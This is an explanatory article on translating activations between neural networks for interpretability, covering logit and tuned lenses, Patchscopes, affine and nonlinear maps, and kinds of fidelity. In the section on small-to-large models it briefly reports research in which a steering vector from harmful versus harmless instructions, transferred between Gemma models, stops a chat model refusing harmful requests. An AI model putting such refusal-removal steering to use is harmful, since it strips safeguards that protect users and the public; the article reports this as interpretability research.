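# Translating activations between neural networks: nonlinear maps, additional data, and the risk of reading in what is not there

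## What is a mapping between activation spaces, and what makes one faithful?

A mapping between activation spaces is a function that converts the internal vectors of one neural network into vectors that another network, or another layer of the same network, can use. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what neural networks compute and how, build such mappings to read one model with the help of another. For example, a large language model can describe in words what a small one has computed, once a mapping has converted the small model's vectors into ones the large model can use. The description will be inaccurate if the mapping loses content that was in the small model's vectors, as a poor one does, or adds content that was not there, as a very flexible one can.

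### Activations and their coordinates

A language model splits its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and each token position it computes a list of numbers, and this list is the activation. The length of the list is the model's width: 1,600 in the largest version of GPT-2, and 512 in Pythia-70m, one of a family of small open models that the research group EleutherAI released. Most current language models are transformers, an architecture in which each layer computes an update and adds it to the activation it received:

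h(ℓ+1) = h(ℓ) + F(h(ℓ))

Here h(ℓ) is the activation at layer ℓ and F is the update, which can also depend on activations at earlier token positions. The activation is the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) called this sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Layers pass information to one another only through it.

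Two models of different width cannot use each other's activations directly, because their activation vectors differ in length. Equal width does not solve the problem, because the residual stream has no privileged basis. Its coordinates could be rotated, and the weights adjusted to match, without changing what the model does. To see this, let R be a rotation matrix with inverse Rᵀ, and replace every activation h with Rh. A matrix W that takes its input from the stream becomes WRᵀ, and its output stays the same because WRᵀRh = Wh. A matrix V that adds its output to the stream becomes RV, so its output is in the rotated coordinates.

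The one remaining obstacle to this symmetry is the normalisation step, which rescales the activation before each layer. RMSNorm divides the vector by its root-mean-square size. Rotation doesn't change that size, so the symmetry is exact, as *ARO* (2026) explains. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, but *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) shows how to rewrite it as RMSNorm and absorb the difference into the neighbouring matrices.

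Training starts from random weights and scores only the model's output, so nothing pushes two separate runs toward the same rotation. The coordinates within one model are not wholly arbitrary, however. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found that individual coordinates acquire special significance in practice, and tentatively attributed this to Adam, a widely used training algorithm that rescales each dimension separately. This does not align two models, since a coordinate with a special role in one may have a different role in the other.

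McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, measured the mismatch on nine Pythia-70m models that share an architecture and differ in their random seed. The test used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks activations down into a dictionary of features and then rebuilds them. McCann trained the autoencoder on one model, applied it to the activations of another, and scored the rebuilt vectors by explained variance, or R²:

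R² = 1 − (squared error of the prediction) / (squared error of always guessing the mean)

A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than predicting the mean, and a negative score is worse than predicting the mean. Without conversion, the average score ranged from 0.75 down to −2.11 across the six layers and was negative from the third layer onward. A single rotation, fitted on one batch of activations from both models, raised it to between 0.85 and 0.99. The fitted rotations were statistically indistinguishable from random ones, as one would expect if training makes no rotation more likely than another. This is a preprint by one independent researcher on very small models, and McCann lists replication on models above 10 billion parameters as an open test.

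### The patching operation

*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) describes in general terms what a researcher can do with a converted activation. The researcher runs the source model on some text, records the activation h at one layer and one token position, and applies the mapping function f to it. They then run the same model or a different one on another prompt, replace the activation at a chosen layer and position with f(h), and take the text the model goes on to generate as the reading.

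Five choices define the second run: the prompt, the token position within it, the map f, the receiving model, and the insertion layer. Ghandeharioun and colleagues call the receiving model the "target model", but other researchers use that phrase for the model under study.

In one example from Ghandeharioun and colleagues, the second prompt lists three names with short descriptions (the first is "Syria: Country in the Middle East") and ends with a bare "x". They replaced the activation at the "x" with the one at the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales", so that the model would continue the pattern with a description. The source and receiving models were both Vicuna 13B, an open chat model, and f left the vector unchanged. Activations from the first two layers led to "Country in the United Kingdom", those from layers 4 and 5 to descriptions of a royal title, and the one from layer 6 to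 a description of Diana. The researchers concluded that the model assembles the entity gradually over its early layers, starting from the last word and working backwards.

They also cautioned that the computation after the insertion can add information of its own, so a correct description does not prove that the inserted vector contained all the information in the description. The original text can contribute only through that vector, because the text is not part of the second run's input. Strictly, then, a correct description shows that the information can be decoded from the activation with the help of the later computation.

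Their appendix has examples in which the added material is easy to spot. For the name "Dwayne Johnson", activations from the first two layers produced "& Johnson" followed by a description of a pharmaceutical multinational. The early activation presumably held little more than the surname, and the company was added in the receiving run. For "Paris Hilton", the readings were correct at layers 5 and 6, but from layer 7 the output became phrases such as "Placeholder for a variable or concept". The earlier layers had already processed the "x" in the receiving prompt before the insertion, so the output described that "x" instead. Ghandeharioun and colleagues call this placeholder contamination. Both errors occurred within a single model, without a translator.

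### From copying to learned maps

The simplest map is the identity, f(h) = h. The logit lens, which nostalgebraist introduced in *interpreting GPT* in 2020, uses this map. The last step of a language model converts the final activation into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies this step to activations from earlier layers, skipping the layers in between. In the terms of Patchscopes, this is patching an activation into the last layer of the same model.

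On GPT-2, this gave sensible early guesses that moved towards the final answer. nostalgebraist attributed this success to the network's additive structure, which makes it easy for a layer to leave the coordinates unchanged, and to weight decay, a training penalty that favours many small changes over a few large ones. In the same post, nostalgebraist noted that a model could rotate its activations at every layer and still compute exactly the same thing, but the lens would then fail.

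*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reported that the logit lens struggled on the later models GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT-125M. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top guess was often just the input token. The assumption that layers share the same coordinates is therefore doubtful even within one model. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) cites recent work that directly measures the rotation from each layer to the next.

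A linear map, f(h) = Mh, multiplies the activation by a matrix instead of copying it unchanged. In *Jump to Conclusions*, Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023) ran 9,000 Wikipedia sentences through a model and, at one random position in each sentence, recorded the activation at an earlier and at a later layer. Two activations computed on the same input are called paired activations, and maps are usually fitted to them. The matrix M minimises the total squared distance between Mh and the later activation. In GPT-2, the linear map gave the model's actual top token more often than copying did, by more than 20 percentage points at most layers. In BERT, an older model that fills in masked words, copying scored close to zero throughout the first ten layers, while the matrix recovered a fair share of the final predictions.

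An affine map, f(h) = Mh + b, adds a constant offset b to a linear map. Belrose and colleagues used one for each layer in their tuned lens. The layers that the lens skips would have added an amount to the activation that is not zero on average, so b supplies the missing mean. M corrects for the shift in coordinates between the layer in question and the last one. The tuned lens's predictions had much lower perplexity than those of the logit lens, meaning that they gave the actual next token more probability. They were also far less biased than those of the logit lens, which in GPT-Neo-2.7B systematically favoured some words over others by 4 to 5 bits at most layers.

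The tuned lens also differs from the linear shortcut in its training objective. The linear shortcut is trained to produce a vector close to the final activation, whereas Belrose and colleagues trained the tuned lens so that predictions from the converted vector would match the model's own final predictions. They did this by minimising the KL divergence, a measure of the gap between two probability distributions. They used the model's predictions as the target rather than the correct next word because a translator trained on correct answers would reduce its loss by learning things that the model itself had not learned.

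Ghandeharioun and colleagues allow for affine maps and "even more complex functions that incorporate other sources of data", but give no example of the latter there. In an appendix, they conjecture that a more expressive map could recover facts from late layers, where their readings became less accurate, and they leave the test to future work. *Can Large Language Models Explain Their Internal Mechanisms?*, a web explainer by several of the same researchers (Hussein, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2024), also treats what more complex transformations could do as an open question.

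The phrase covers two separate changes. A researcher can make the function more complex without additional data, by fitting a small neural network to the same paired activations, or add data while keeping the map affine, by using labels or activations from a third model. These changes carry different risks. Either could improve a translation, so an experiment that makes both at once cannot show which one helped.

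### The cross-model experiment of 2024

Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested whether a larger model can be used to interpret a smaller one's activations, with affine maps between the two activation spaces. They fitted the maps on 10,000 text samples from the Pile, a large public text collection, and kept 2,000 for evaluation.

The first test measured next-token prediction in pairs of models from the Vicuna and Pythia families. The researchers used the affine map to insert an activation from the smaller model into the larger one, then checked whether the resulting top token was the right one. Across the grid of layer pairs tested, the share of matches peaked at 0.7 for Vicuna and 0.8 for Pythia, and many pairs did worse. Inserting the activation at an early layer of the larger model worked best, and layers at corresponding depths matched better than others.

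In the second test, the larger model described entities. The researchers took the 200 most popular and 200 least popular subjects in PopQA, a question-answering dataset, and converted activations from the first ten layers of Vicuna 7B for use in Vicuna 13B. They compared each description with a short one from Wikipedia using RougeL, a score based on shared word sequences. Patching from the 7B model into the 13B model generally gave better descriptions than patching the 7B model into itself, for both popular and rare entities, although rare entities scored much lower overall. The improvement did not extend to Pythia, where the 6.9B model already produced better descriptions than the 12B model and patching into the larger model was less effective.

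The Vicuna result showed that translating activations between models can work. It is weaker evidence that the map is faithful, because the outputs were scored against Wikipedia and not against the smaller model. A higher score could mean that Vicuna 13B described the 7B activation's contents better, or that it recognised the name and filled in the rest from its own training. RougeL would rise in either case. The caveat about later computation therefore matters more across models than within one, since a larger receiving model usually has more to add.

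The test also covered only pairs of models from the same family. Ghandeharioun and colleagues listed maps between families, and perhaps between architectures, as future work, and they did not try a nonlinear map. Both Vicuna models date from 2023, and researchers have since trained language models specifically to take in activations and describe them in words. The experiment is best read as the first demonstration of a method that others later developed.

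### Three kinds of fidelity

Calling a map faithful can mean at least three things, and published scores usually cover only one or two of them.

Predictive fidelity is how closely the converted vector matches the receiving model's own activation on the same input, and it is usually measured by R². Yom Din and colleagues calculated R² for each coordinate and averaged the results, which weights every coordinate equally. If the squared errors are summed over all coordinates first, the coordinates with the largest variance dominate. Two R² values are therefore comparable only if they were calculated the same way.

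Functional fidelity is how well the receiving model works when it continues from the converted vector. The share of matching top tokens and the KL divergence both measure it. Content fidelity is whether the information in the reading was present in the source model rather than added by the translator. Both measures compare the converted vector with the receiving model, so neither can establish content fidelity.

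A map can have high predictive fidelity and still lose information that the receiving model uses. Suppose that the receiving model's activations have a total variance of 100, with 99 along a direction that tracks position in the text and 1 along the direction that later layers use to choose between "Paris" and "Rome". A map that gets the position exactly right but always writes the average value for the city has a pooled R² of 1 − 1/100, or 0.99, but later layers can't use its output to choose between the two cities.

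Now suppose a better map also gets the city right, but only because training on labelled examples taught it to output "Paris" whenever the source activation indicates France. If the source model never computed the capital, both scores would be nearly perfect, but the reading would still misdescribe the source model.

The uneven variances in this example are realistic. Belrose and colleagues found two outlier dimensions in Pythia 12B that dominate the variance of its activations from layer 4 onward.

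McCann's experiments show that vectors with no content can still get a high reconstruction score. In a toy transformer of about 104,000 parameters, the fitted rotation restored the autoencoder's explained variance to between 0.976 and 0.990. Random noise with the same mean and covariance as real activations scored between 0.94 and 0.98. Since the noise corresponds to no input, a score in this range shows mainly that the vectors have the right overall distribution. McCann also compared individual features in the Pythia models. Even after the rotation, the average correlation between a feature's activity in one model and in another was only 0.25 to 0.44, depending on the layer. The rotation accounts for much of the difference between the models, but the reconstruction score alone makes the match look closer than it is.

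To test content, researchers have to go back to the source model. For the tuned lens, Belrose and colleagues identified the directions in activation space that most influenced the lens's output, removed them from the model's own activations, and ran the rest of the model. Removing these directions also tended to have a disproportionate effect on the model's predictions, which is evidence that the lens relied on features the model itself was using.

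## How far does an affine map get?

Most researchers who convert activations between language models use an affine map. They can compute it directly from paired activations, and its limits are easy to state. A nonlinear map or additional data is worth using only if it recovers something an affine map loses, so the first step is to measure those losses.

### Fitting the map

Let h_A and h_B be paired activations from the source model and the receiving model. The method of least squares chooses the matrix M and the offset b with the smallest total squared error:

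minimise Σ ‖h_B − M h_A − b‖²

The solution has a closed form, M = C_BA C_AA⁻¹, where C_AA is the covariance matrix of the source activations and C_BA is the matrix of covariances between receiving and source coordinates. The shift b is then chosen so that the map sends the average source activation to the average receiving activation.

Take M = [[0, −2], [1, 0]], written row by row, and b = (3, 1). For the activation (1, 2), the first output coordinate is 0·1 − 2·2 + 3 = −1 and the second is 1·1 + 0·2 + 1 = 2, so (1, 2) goes to (−1, 2). M rotates the plane by a quarter-turn and then doubles horizontal distances, and b shifts the result.

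Real maps are much larger. Activations have 2,304 coordinates in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and 3,584 in its larger sibling Gemma-2-9B, so a matrix between them has about 8.3 million entries. If there are fewer texts than source coordinates, infinitely many matrices reproduce the training pairs exactly, and most of them do badly on new text. Ridge regression deals with this by adding a penalty on the squared entries of M:

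minimise Σ ‖h_B − M h_A − b‖² + α‖M‖²

A larger α shrinks M, most strongly along directions in which the source activations vary little, where the data constrain the fit least. Researchers usually choose α on held-out texts, and they report R² on texts not used in the fit.

Orthogonal Procrustes allows only a rotation, possibly with a reflection. After subtracting the means, the researcher computes the singular value decomposition C_BA = USVᵀ and sets M = UVᵀ. This map preserves lengths and angles, so it could not reproduce the doubling in the example. If the models differ in width, mapping to the wider one places the smaller space undistorted inside the larger, while mapping to the narrower one drops some directions.

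R² penalizes rotations because they cannot shrink their predictions. Suppose a rotated source coordinate and the matching receiving coordinate both have variance 1 and correlate at r. The mean squared error is then 2 − 2r, which gives an R² of 2r − 1. Least squares can multiply the prediction by r, which gives an R² of r². At r = 0.4, the rotation has an R² of −0.2 and the shrunken prediction has an R² of 0.16, although the two predictions differ only in scale.

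### Converting directions

Often a researcher wants to convert a direction rather than a whole activation. A steering vector is a displacement δ that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, for instance to make it answer in French. The offset cancels when they convert it:

(M(h + δ) + b) − (Mh + b) = Mδ

In the example, the displacement (1, 0) goes to (0, 1) from any starting point.

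A linear probe is a direction w whose score w·h is high when a concept is present. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) explains why converting a probe requires a different rule from converting a steering vector. Let N be the matrix of a second map, fitted from the receiving model back to the source model, so that h_A ≈ N h_B + c. Then w·h_A ≈ (Nᵀw)·h_B plus a constant, so the converted probe is Nᵀw. In the two-dimensional example, where N is the exact inverse of M, the direction (1, 1) becomes (−2, 1) as a steering vector but (−½, 1) as a probe. With a rotation, the two rules give the same answer.

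### Why one matrix might be enough

According to the linear representation hypothesis, language models represent features, such as "this text is in French", as directions in activation space. An activation is then a constant plus the sum of the active features' directions, each weighted by the feature's strength. If two models use the same features at the same strengths, a single affine map can convert each feature's direction in the source model to its direction in the target model.

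Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, proposed that an affine map exists between models that share a tokenizer and training data, since both models have to capture the same regularities. They treat each model's activations as a linear projection of one larger, universal space. This argument gives an exact map only if the source model's projection keeps everything that the receiving model's does. Suppose the universal space has coordinates u₁, u₂ and u₃, and the source model keeps the first two while the receiving model keeps the last two. No function can then recover u₃ from the source model's activations unless u₃ is determined by u₁ and u₂. The problem is likely to be worst when the source model is the smaller one.

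Bello and colleagues also offered direct evidence from two sparse-autoencoder dictionaries, one for Gemma-2-2B and one for Gemma-2-9B, each with 16,384 feature vectors. They predicted each vector in the 2B dictionary from the vector with the same index in the 9B dictionary. The total error (the square root of the summed squared errors) was about 114, far below the error for random matrices, and they called this strong evidence.

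However, two unrelated dictionaries would produce almost the same figure by chance. Dictionary vectors normally have length 1, so their squared entries add up to 16,384. A least-squares fit with 3,584 free coefficients for each coordinate removes about 3,584 of that even when the dictionaries are unrelated, and the square root of the remaining 12,800 is 113. The random matrices presumably had larger entries and therefore larger errors. Separately trained dictionaries also do not list their features in the same order, so this comparison could hardly have detected a match. The evidence for the hypothesis therefore has to come from the steering experiments.

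An affine map can fail even if the two models hold the same information, for example when a feature lies on a curve in one model and on a line in the other. Suppose the source model stores an angle θ as the point (cos θ, sin θ) on a circle, and the receiving model stores θ itself. An affine map can stretch the circle into an ellipse but cannot unroll it into a line. For angles spread evenly from −π to π, the best affine map has an R² of 6/π², or about 0.61. If both models used a circle, an affine map could translate the angle perfectly. Researchers have found nonlinear features in language models, as Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) note in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, but it is unknown how often two models store the same feature in different shapes.

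Unequal widths are a second obstacle. An affine map from 2,304 to 3,584 coordinates can vary its output along at most 2,304 directions, so the output is constant along at least 1,280 others. A smooth nonlinear map can make the set of outputs curved but cannot increase its dimension.

Models with different tokenizers can split a text at different places, so their activations do not pair up token by token. Bello and colleagues restrict their hypothesis to models with a shared tokenizer for this reason. Researchers who translate between model families often pair only the activations at the last token of each text.

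### From small models to large ones

To test steering, Bello and colleagues fitted affine maps between Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, using ten million tokens of the Pile for the base models and adding chat data for the chat versions. One steering vector was the difference between a model's average activations on 128 harmless instructions and on 128 harmful ones. Adding this vector can stop a chat model from refusing harmful requests. A vector converted from either model had much the same effect in the other as that model's own vector. The researchers measured the effect by having GPT-4.1 judge 15 responses at each steering strength.

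They also steered the 9B model on a set of multiple-choice tasks, once with its own vectors and once with vectors from the 2B model. On most of the tasks, the model's preferences between the two answers under one set of vectors correlated strongly with its preferences under the other.

Their formula for converting a steering vector adds the offset b, which should cancel by the argument above. In the two-dimensional example, the formula would send (1, 0) to (3, 2) instead of (0, 1). The extra term pushes every converted vector in the same direction, and it is unclear how much this affected their results.

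Chen and colleagues used model stitching, which runs the first layers of one model, converts the resulting activation, and passes it to the later layers of another. They trained maps in both directions together, penalizing any difference between a vector and the result of converting it to the other model's space and back. They trained on OpenWebText, which is mostly English web pages. They then tested steering vectors for 20 European languages on 163 English prompts that did not ask for another language.

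Results varied widely by language. The 2B model's German vector, once converted, made the 9B model answer in German 83% of the time, compared with 85% for the 9B model's own vector. For Greek the figures were 4% and 87%, and for Czech 0% and 55%. But for French the converted vector reached 69% and the 9B model's own only 9%, so the 9B model's own vector is not always a good basis for comparison.

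Conversion worked better for languages that are common in OpenWebText, probably because a rare language contributes little to the total squared error, so minimizing that error does little to make the map accurate for that language's direction. Steering chat models to follow formatting instructions worked less well, and Chen and colleagues suspect a similar cause. They computed the steering vectors at the end of a chat prompt, where the activations depend on special formatting tokens that the maps were never trained on.

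### Between model families

*Thinking in Different Spaces* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, 2026) tested 20 pairs of models, most of them from different families. The source models had 7 to 70 billion parameters and the receiving models 1 to 3.8 billion. The researchers fitted ridge maps to last-token activations on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and on the arithmetic problems of GSM8K. Averaged over model pairs and layers, R² was about 0.50 on TruthfulQA and 0.40 on GSM8K. Shuffling how the activations were paired made R² negative, so the maps captured a real correspondence.

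A rotation scored worse than the shuffled fit, with an average R² of −0.56 on TruthfulQA. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that the spaces of different architectures are compatible under affine maps but not under rotations. The rotation's lack of shrinkage could account for much of this result. Sadeghi and Becker compared maps by how well converted probes worked, and found rotations about as good as ridge maps in 10 of 12 cases.

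Armstrong and colleagues then took the questions that the source model answered correctly and the receiving model did not. They blended the converted activation into the receiving model's own:

h_new = (1 − α)h_B + αĥ

Here ĥ is the converted activation, rescaled to the size of h_B, and α is now the strength of the intervention. The intervention corrected an average of 25% of the errors on both benchmarks, ranging from 14% to 50% on TruthfulQA and from 8.5% to 43% on GSM8K.

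These rates are probably too high. Each is the best of 128 combinations of layers and strengths, and the researchers give no correction rate for shuffled or random vectors, which might also correct some answers. Pairs with a higher R² did not have more of their errors corrected (the correlation was −0.07). On the arithmetic problems, the correction rate fell to zero whenever α was 0.8 or more. Mixing in a little of the converted vector could help there, but the receiving model could not work from the converted vector alone.

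The maps also failed on the kind of question they were not fitted on. Maps fitted on TruthfulQA had an average R² of −3.8 on GSM8K, and maps fitted on GSM8K averaged −1.7 on TruthfulQA. Armstrong and colleagues take this as evidence that verbal and mathematical reasoning occupy orthogonal subspaces, but a simpler explanation is the small training set. They fitted each map on 200 questions, which cover at most 200 directions in a space with thousands of dimensions. For the rest of an activation, a map fitted on TruthfulQA falls back on the TruthfulQA average, which is wrong for arithmetic. That error is enough to make R² negative.

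Sadeghi and Becker used far more varied data, 12,800 sentences and half-sentences from Wikipedia, to fit ridge maps between three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. R² was 0.48 to 0.70 on held-out sentences. It fell to 0.13 to 0.47, but did not collapse, on the texts for the two concepts they studied, truthfulness and sentiment.

They then converted probes and steering vectors between all three models and compared each with the receiving model's own (native) version. They scored probes by AUROC, the chance that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it (0.5 is guessing). Converted probes kept 81% to 91% of the native probe's margin above 0.5. For steering, they set the strengths so that every vector disturbed predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. Converted steering vectors kept 44% to 93% of the native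 vector's effect. Steering lost more than probing in 11 of the 12 comparisons.

The gap is partly due to the measures. The native probes had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, and near that ceiling a probe can lose much of its power to separate the classes with little change in AUROC. On a scale without this ceiling, converted probes kept 65% to 79% of the native probes' separation, and steering lost more than probing in 9 of the 12 comparisons. Sadeghi and Becker add that some of the steering loss may come from the maps rather than from a real difference between the models.

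When probes were converted with the rule for steering vectors, every probe carried into Gemma lost nearly all its accuracy, with at most 17% of the margin left. A researcher who made this mistake could easily conclude that the models did not share the concept.

### A high score and a failed insertion

In *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, Zhang and Xin (2026) tried to pass a reasoning state directly from one model to another. Both models read a short context and a question that takes several steps to answer. They used a linear map to convert activations from layer 8 of Pythia-160M, then inserted the results at layer 16 of Pythia-410M. The two models share a tokenizer, so the tokens matched one to one. The map scored well on measures of fit, with an R² of 0.883 and an average cosine similarity of 0.974 to the receiving model's own activations,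 all scaled to length 1.

With its own activations, the receiving model gave the correct answer somewhere in its output for 8.8% of the 396 questions. Replacing them with the converted activations cut this to 0.3%. The converted vectors were about 80 times too short because the researchers had trained the map on activations scaled to length 1. Correcting the length raised the figure only to 0.8%. A blend with 30% of the converted activation scored 4.9%. Adding a very small amount of the converted activation scored 9.3%, which is not a reliable gain over 8.8%.

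Inserting the receiving model's own activations by the same procedure changed nothing, so the procedure was not at fault. Converted activations from the wrong question scored 0.5% to 0.6%, about the same as those from the right question. This comparison is more informative than the R² because it tests whether the receiving model used anything specific to the question, and there is no sign that it did.

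A vector with a cosine of 0.974 can still be very harmful. It has an error at right angles to the correct vector, about 23% as long as the correct vector. As in the Paris and Rome example, the part that distinguishes one answer from another could easily be smaller than this error.

Zhang and Xin tested only one pair of small models at one depth, on a task that the receiving model almost always failed. The smaller model may have had little to offer, and passing on its written notes did not help either. Still, the result shows that a map can have good predictive fidelity but very poor functional fidelity.

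### The case for staying linear

Armstrong and colleagues deliberately decided against a more flexible map, though results like these make one an obvious next step. An affine map applies the same operation to every activation, so when it succeeds, the two spaces must already have had a similar layout. A nonlinear map can bend each region of the space separately, so it can make two models appear to agree when the agreement comes from the map.

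Suppose the source model stores two independent yes-or-no facts about a text, each in its own coordinate, and the receiving model stores whether the two facts differ. No affine map does better than always guessing the average, so the best R² it can reach is 0. A small neural network can compute the answer exactly and reach an R² of 1. Anyone reading the converted vector would then think the source model had compared the two facts, when the network had made the comparison.

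Using a linear map reduces this risk but does not remove it. Least squares can learn the France-to-Paris shortcut from the previous section even without labels, if the training texts about France usually mention Paris. A matrix with millions of entries can encode many such associations.

An affine map can also miss information that both models contain. In the circle example, both models held the angle, but the affine map lost much of it. A low affine score is therefore weak evidence that two models differ in content, though a high score on varied held-out text is fairly good evidence that their layouts are similar.

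### What a richer map would have to recover

The clearest measure of the shortfall comes from stitching experiments by Chen and colleagues, who report the next-token loss (lower is better) for each model alone and for the smaller model stitched into the larger one. The last two columns show the stitched loss minus each model's own loss.

| Pair | Smaller model | Larger model | Stitched | Above larger | Above smaller |
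|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M into 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| GPT-2 small into medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| Gemma-2 2B into 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 0.92 | 0.76 |

Chen and colleagues describe the smaller model as the bottleneck, and this fits GPT-2 well. The stitched model did almost exactly as well as the smaller model alone, so the affine map left little to recover, unless the larger model's later layers could improve on the smaller model. In the other two pairs, the stitched model was worse than either model alone. For Gemma, 0.16 of the 0.92 corresponds to the difference between the two models, and the other 0.76 arose in the conversion.

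The conversion preserved most of the information. When Chen and colleagues mapped the 2B model's activations into the 9B space and back, the 2B model's loss was 2.53, compared with its usual 2.52. The penalty in their training encourages this reversibility, so the result doesn't show that the information was where the 9B model's later layers could use it. A better map might place it there.

That map need not be nonlinear. Chen and colleagues trained theirs to match activations rather than to keep the loss low. An affine map trained directly on the receiving model's predictions, as in the tuned lens, might close part of the gap. More varied training text could close some more, since the maps did poorly on rare languages and unfamiliar tokens. Only the loss that remains after both changes would be evidence for a nonlinear map.

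## Does a nonlinear map fitted to the same pairs do better?

Suppose that the source model stores a compass direction, at angle t from due east, as the two numbers x = cos t and y = sin t, while the receiving model stores only cos 2t. That number is 1 for both east and west and −1 for both north and south. Four paired activations look like this:

| t | x | y | cos 2t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0 | 1 |
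| 90° | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 180° | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 270° | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Turning from east to west flips the sign of x but leaves the target unchanged, and turning from north to south does the same for y. The best affine map therefore gives both coordinates zero weight and always predicts the average, 0, so its R² is 0. The function x² − y² has an R² of 1, and since cos 2t = cos² t − sin² t, it also matches the target at every other angle.

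A researcher who did not know this formula would probably train a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network. The simplest kind computes f(h) = W₂ ReLU(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), four hidden units are enough to compute |x| − |y|. This function also has an R² of 1 on the four pairs, but at 30 degrees it gives 0.37, while the receiving model stores 0.5.

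A flexible map can fit pairs even when their inputs and targets are unrelated. A map with the terms 1, x, y and x² − y² has four coefficients and can reproduce any four targets at these four points. If the target at 90 degrees changes from −1 to 1, the map ½ + y + ½(x² − y²) fits the altered set perfectly and gives 1.25 at 30 degrees. A perfect fit to the training pairs is therefore no evidence for a flexible map, which should be judged only by its score on held-out pairs.

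How much a nonlinear network can improve on an affine map for held-out pairs depends on the data. Under squared error, the best possible map assigns to each source activation the average of the receiving activations that occur with it. If the activations of the two models were jointly normal, this average would be an affine function of the source activation, and no network could improve on a well-fitted affine map. Real activations are not exactly normal, so a network could do better. With unlimited data, a large enough network would do at least as well as an affine map, but with limited data it may do worse because it has more to estimate. Even a real gain could come from the map's own computation rather than the source model's, as in the angle example, where the map may have done the doubling.

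### A translator between a recurrent model and a transformer

*NinaXander* (Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) connects two frozen language models, the recurrent RWKV-4-Raven-7B and the transformer Tulu-Pythia-6.9b. A recurrent model carries a fixed-size summary of the text from token to token. The researchers deliberately chose an easy pair. Both models have 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and the same tokenizer, and both were first trained on the Pile.

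The translator, called an adapter, works through a shared latent space. Each model has an encoder that converts its activations into that space and a decoder that converts them back. To translate from RWKV to Pythia, the adapter applies RWKV's encoder and then Pythia's decoder. Every encoder and decoder consists of a matrix, a nonlinear block and another matrix. The block passes its input through two more matrices with GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU, between them, then adds the result to the input. The adapter's sixteen 4,096-by-4,096 matrices contain nearly all of its 268.5 million parameters. The same adapter is used for all 32 layers.

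Training minimises this loss, with each term averaged over tokens and coordinates:

‖D_A(z_A + ξ_A) − x_A‖² + ‖D_B(z_B + ξ_B) − x_B‖² + ‖z_A − z_B‖²

Here x_A and x_B are the two models' activations at the same layer and token, after rescaling each coordinate to mean 0 and variance 1. The encoders turn them into the latent vectors z_A and z_B, D_A and D_B are the decoders, and ξ_A and ξ_B are random noise. The terms with decoders penalise errors in reconstructing each activation from its own latent vector, and the remaining term pulls the two latent vectors together. No term compares a translated activation with the receiving model's own activation. Translation is a by-product of this training. If z_A and z_B are nearly equal, Pythia's decoder can take RWKV's latent vector as input in place of Pythia's.

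The encoders could make z_A and z_B coincide by always producing the same constant vector. The noise discourages this, because a decoder cannot recover differences between latent vectors that are small compared with the noise. It worked only in part, since after training a component common to all tokens still made up 65% of the squared length of the latent vectors. Removing this component lowered the correlation between the two models' latent vectors from 0.965 to 0.901.

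Kotama and colleagues trained the adapter on about 232,000 tokens of Alpaca, a set of instructions with responses, and tested it on other parts of Alpaca. Averaged over all layers, R² was 0.559 from RWKV to Pythia and 0.590 from Pythia to RWKV. As a control, they paired each activation with the activation at a randomly chosen token. The correlation between latent vectors fell to 0.000, and R² fell to about −0.6 in both directions. A value of that size is expected, because R² is 1 − (1 + v) = −v when a prediction is unrelated to the target and has v times its variance.

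This control rules out the possibility that the adapter only matches the two overall distributions. It does not measure how well the adapter could fit meaningless pairs, because the researchers shuffled only the test data and did not retrain the adapter on shuffled pairs.

### How much of the gain is due to the nonlinearity?

For comparison, Kotama and colleagues used ridge regression to fit affine maps directly between the models, one for each of five layers in each direction. On the same held-out tokens, the adapter had an R² of 0.558 from RWKV to Pythia, against 0.487 for the affine maps. From Pythia to RWKV, the figures were 0.576 and 0.535.

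Kotama and colleagues also fitted the adapter on more data, using 232,000 tokens compared with 50,400 for each affine map. A least-squares map with p coefficients per output, fitted on n independent examples, has an error on new data of about n/(n − p) times the lowest error any affine map could reach. With p = 4,097, the excess is about 9% for 50,400 tokens and would be about 2% for 232,000. On this estimate, affine maps fitted on as much data as the adapter would have scored about 0.52 and 0.565. The adapter's lead would shrink from 0.071 to about 0.04 in one direction and from 0.041 to about 0.01 in the other. The estimate is rough, since neighbouring tokens are not independent and the ridge penalty already removes some of the excess error.

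The researchers also chose the adapter's final checkpoint by its R² from RWKV to Pythia, measured on data that overlapped the test tokens. This probably favoured the adapter slightly in that direction, where its lead was larger.

Other differences favoured the affine maps. Ridge regression minimises almost exactly the error that R² measures, but the adapter's loss does not include translation error. Each affine map handled one layer, while the adapter had to handle 32. The adapter also lost information even without translation. When Kotama and colleagues encoded and decoded activations of the same model, R² was only 0.695 for RWKV and 0.711 for Pythia, although the identity map would have scored 1.

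The adapter's mapping was mostly affine. An affine map fitted to the adapter's outputs, rather than to the receiving model's activations, explained 86.6% of the variance in those outputs from RWKV to Pythia and 88.0% from Pythia to RWKV.

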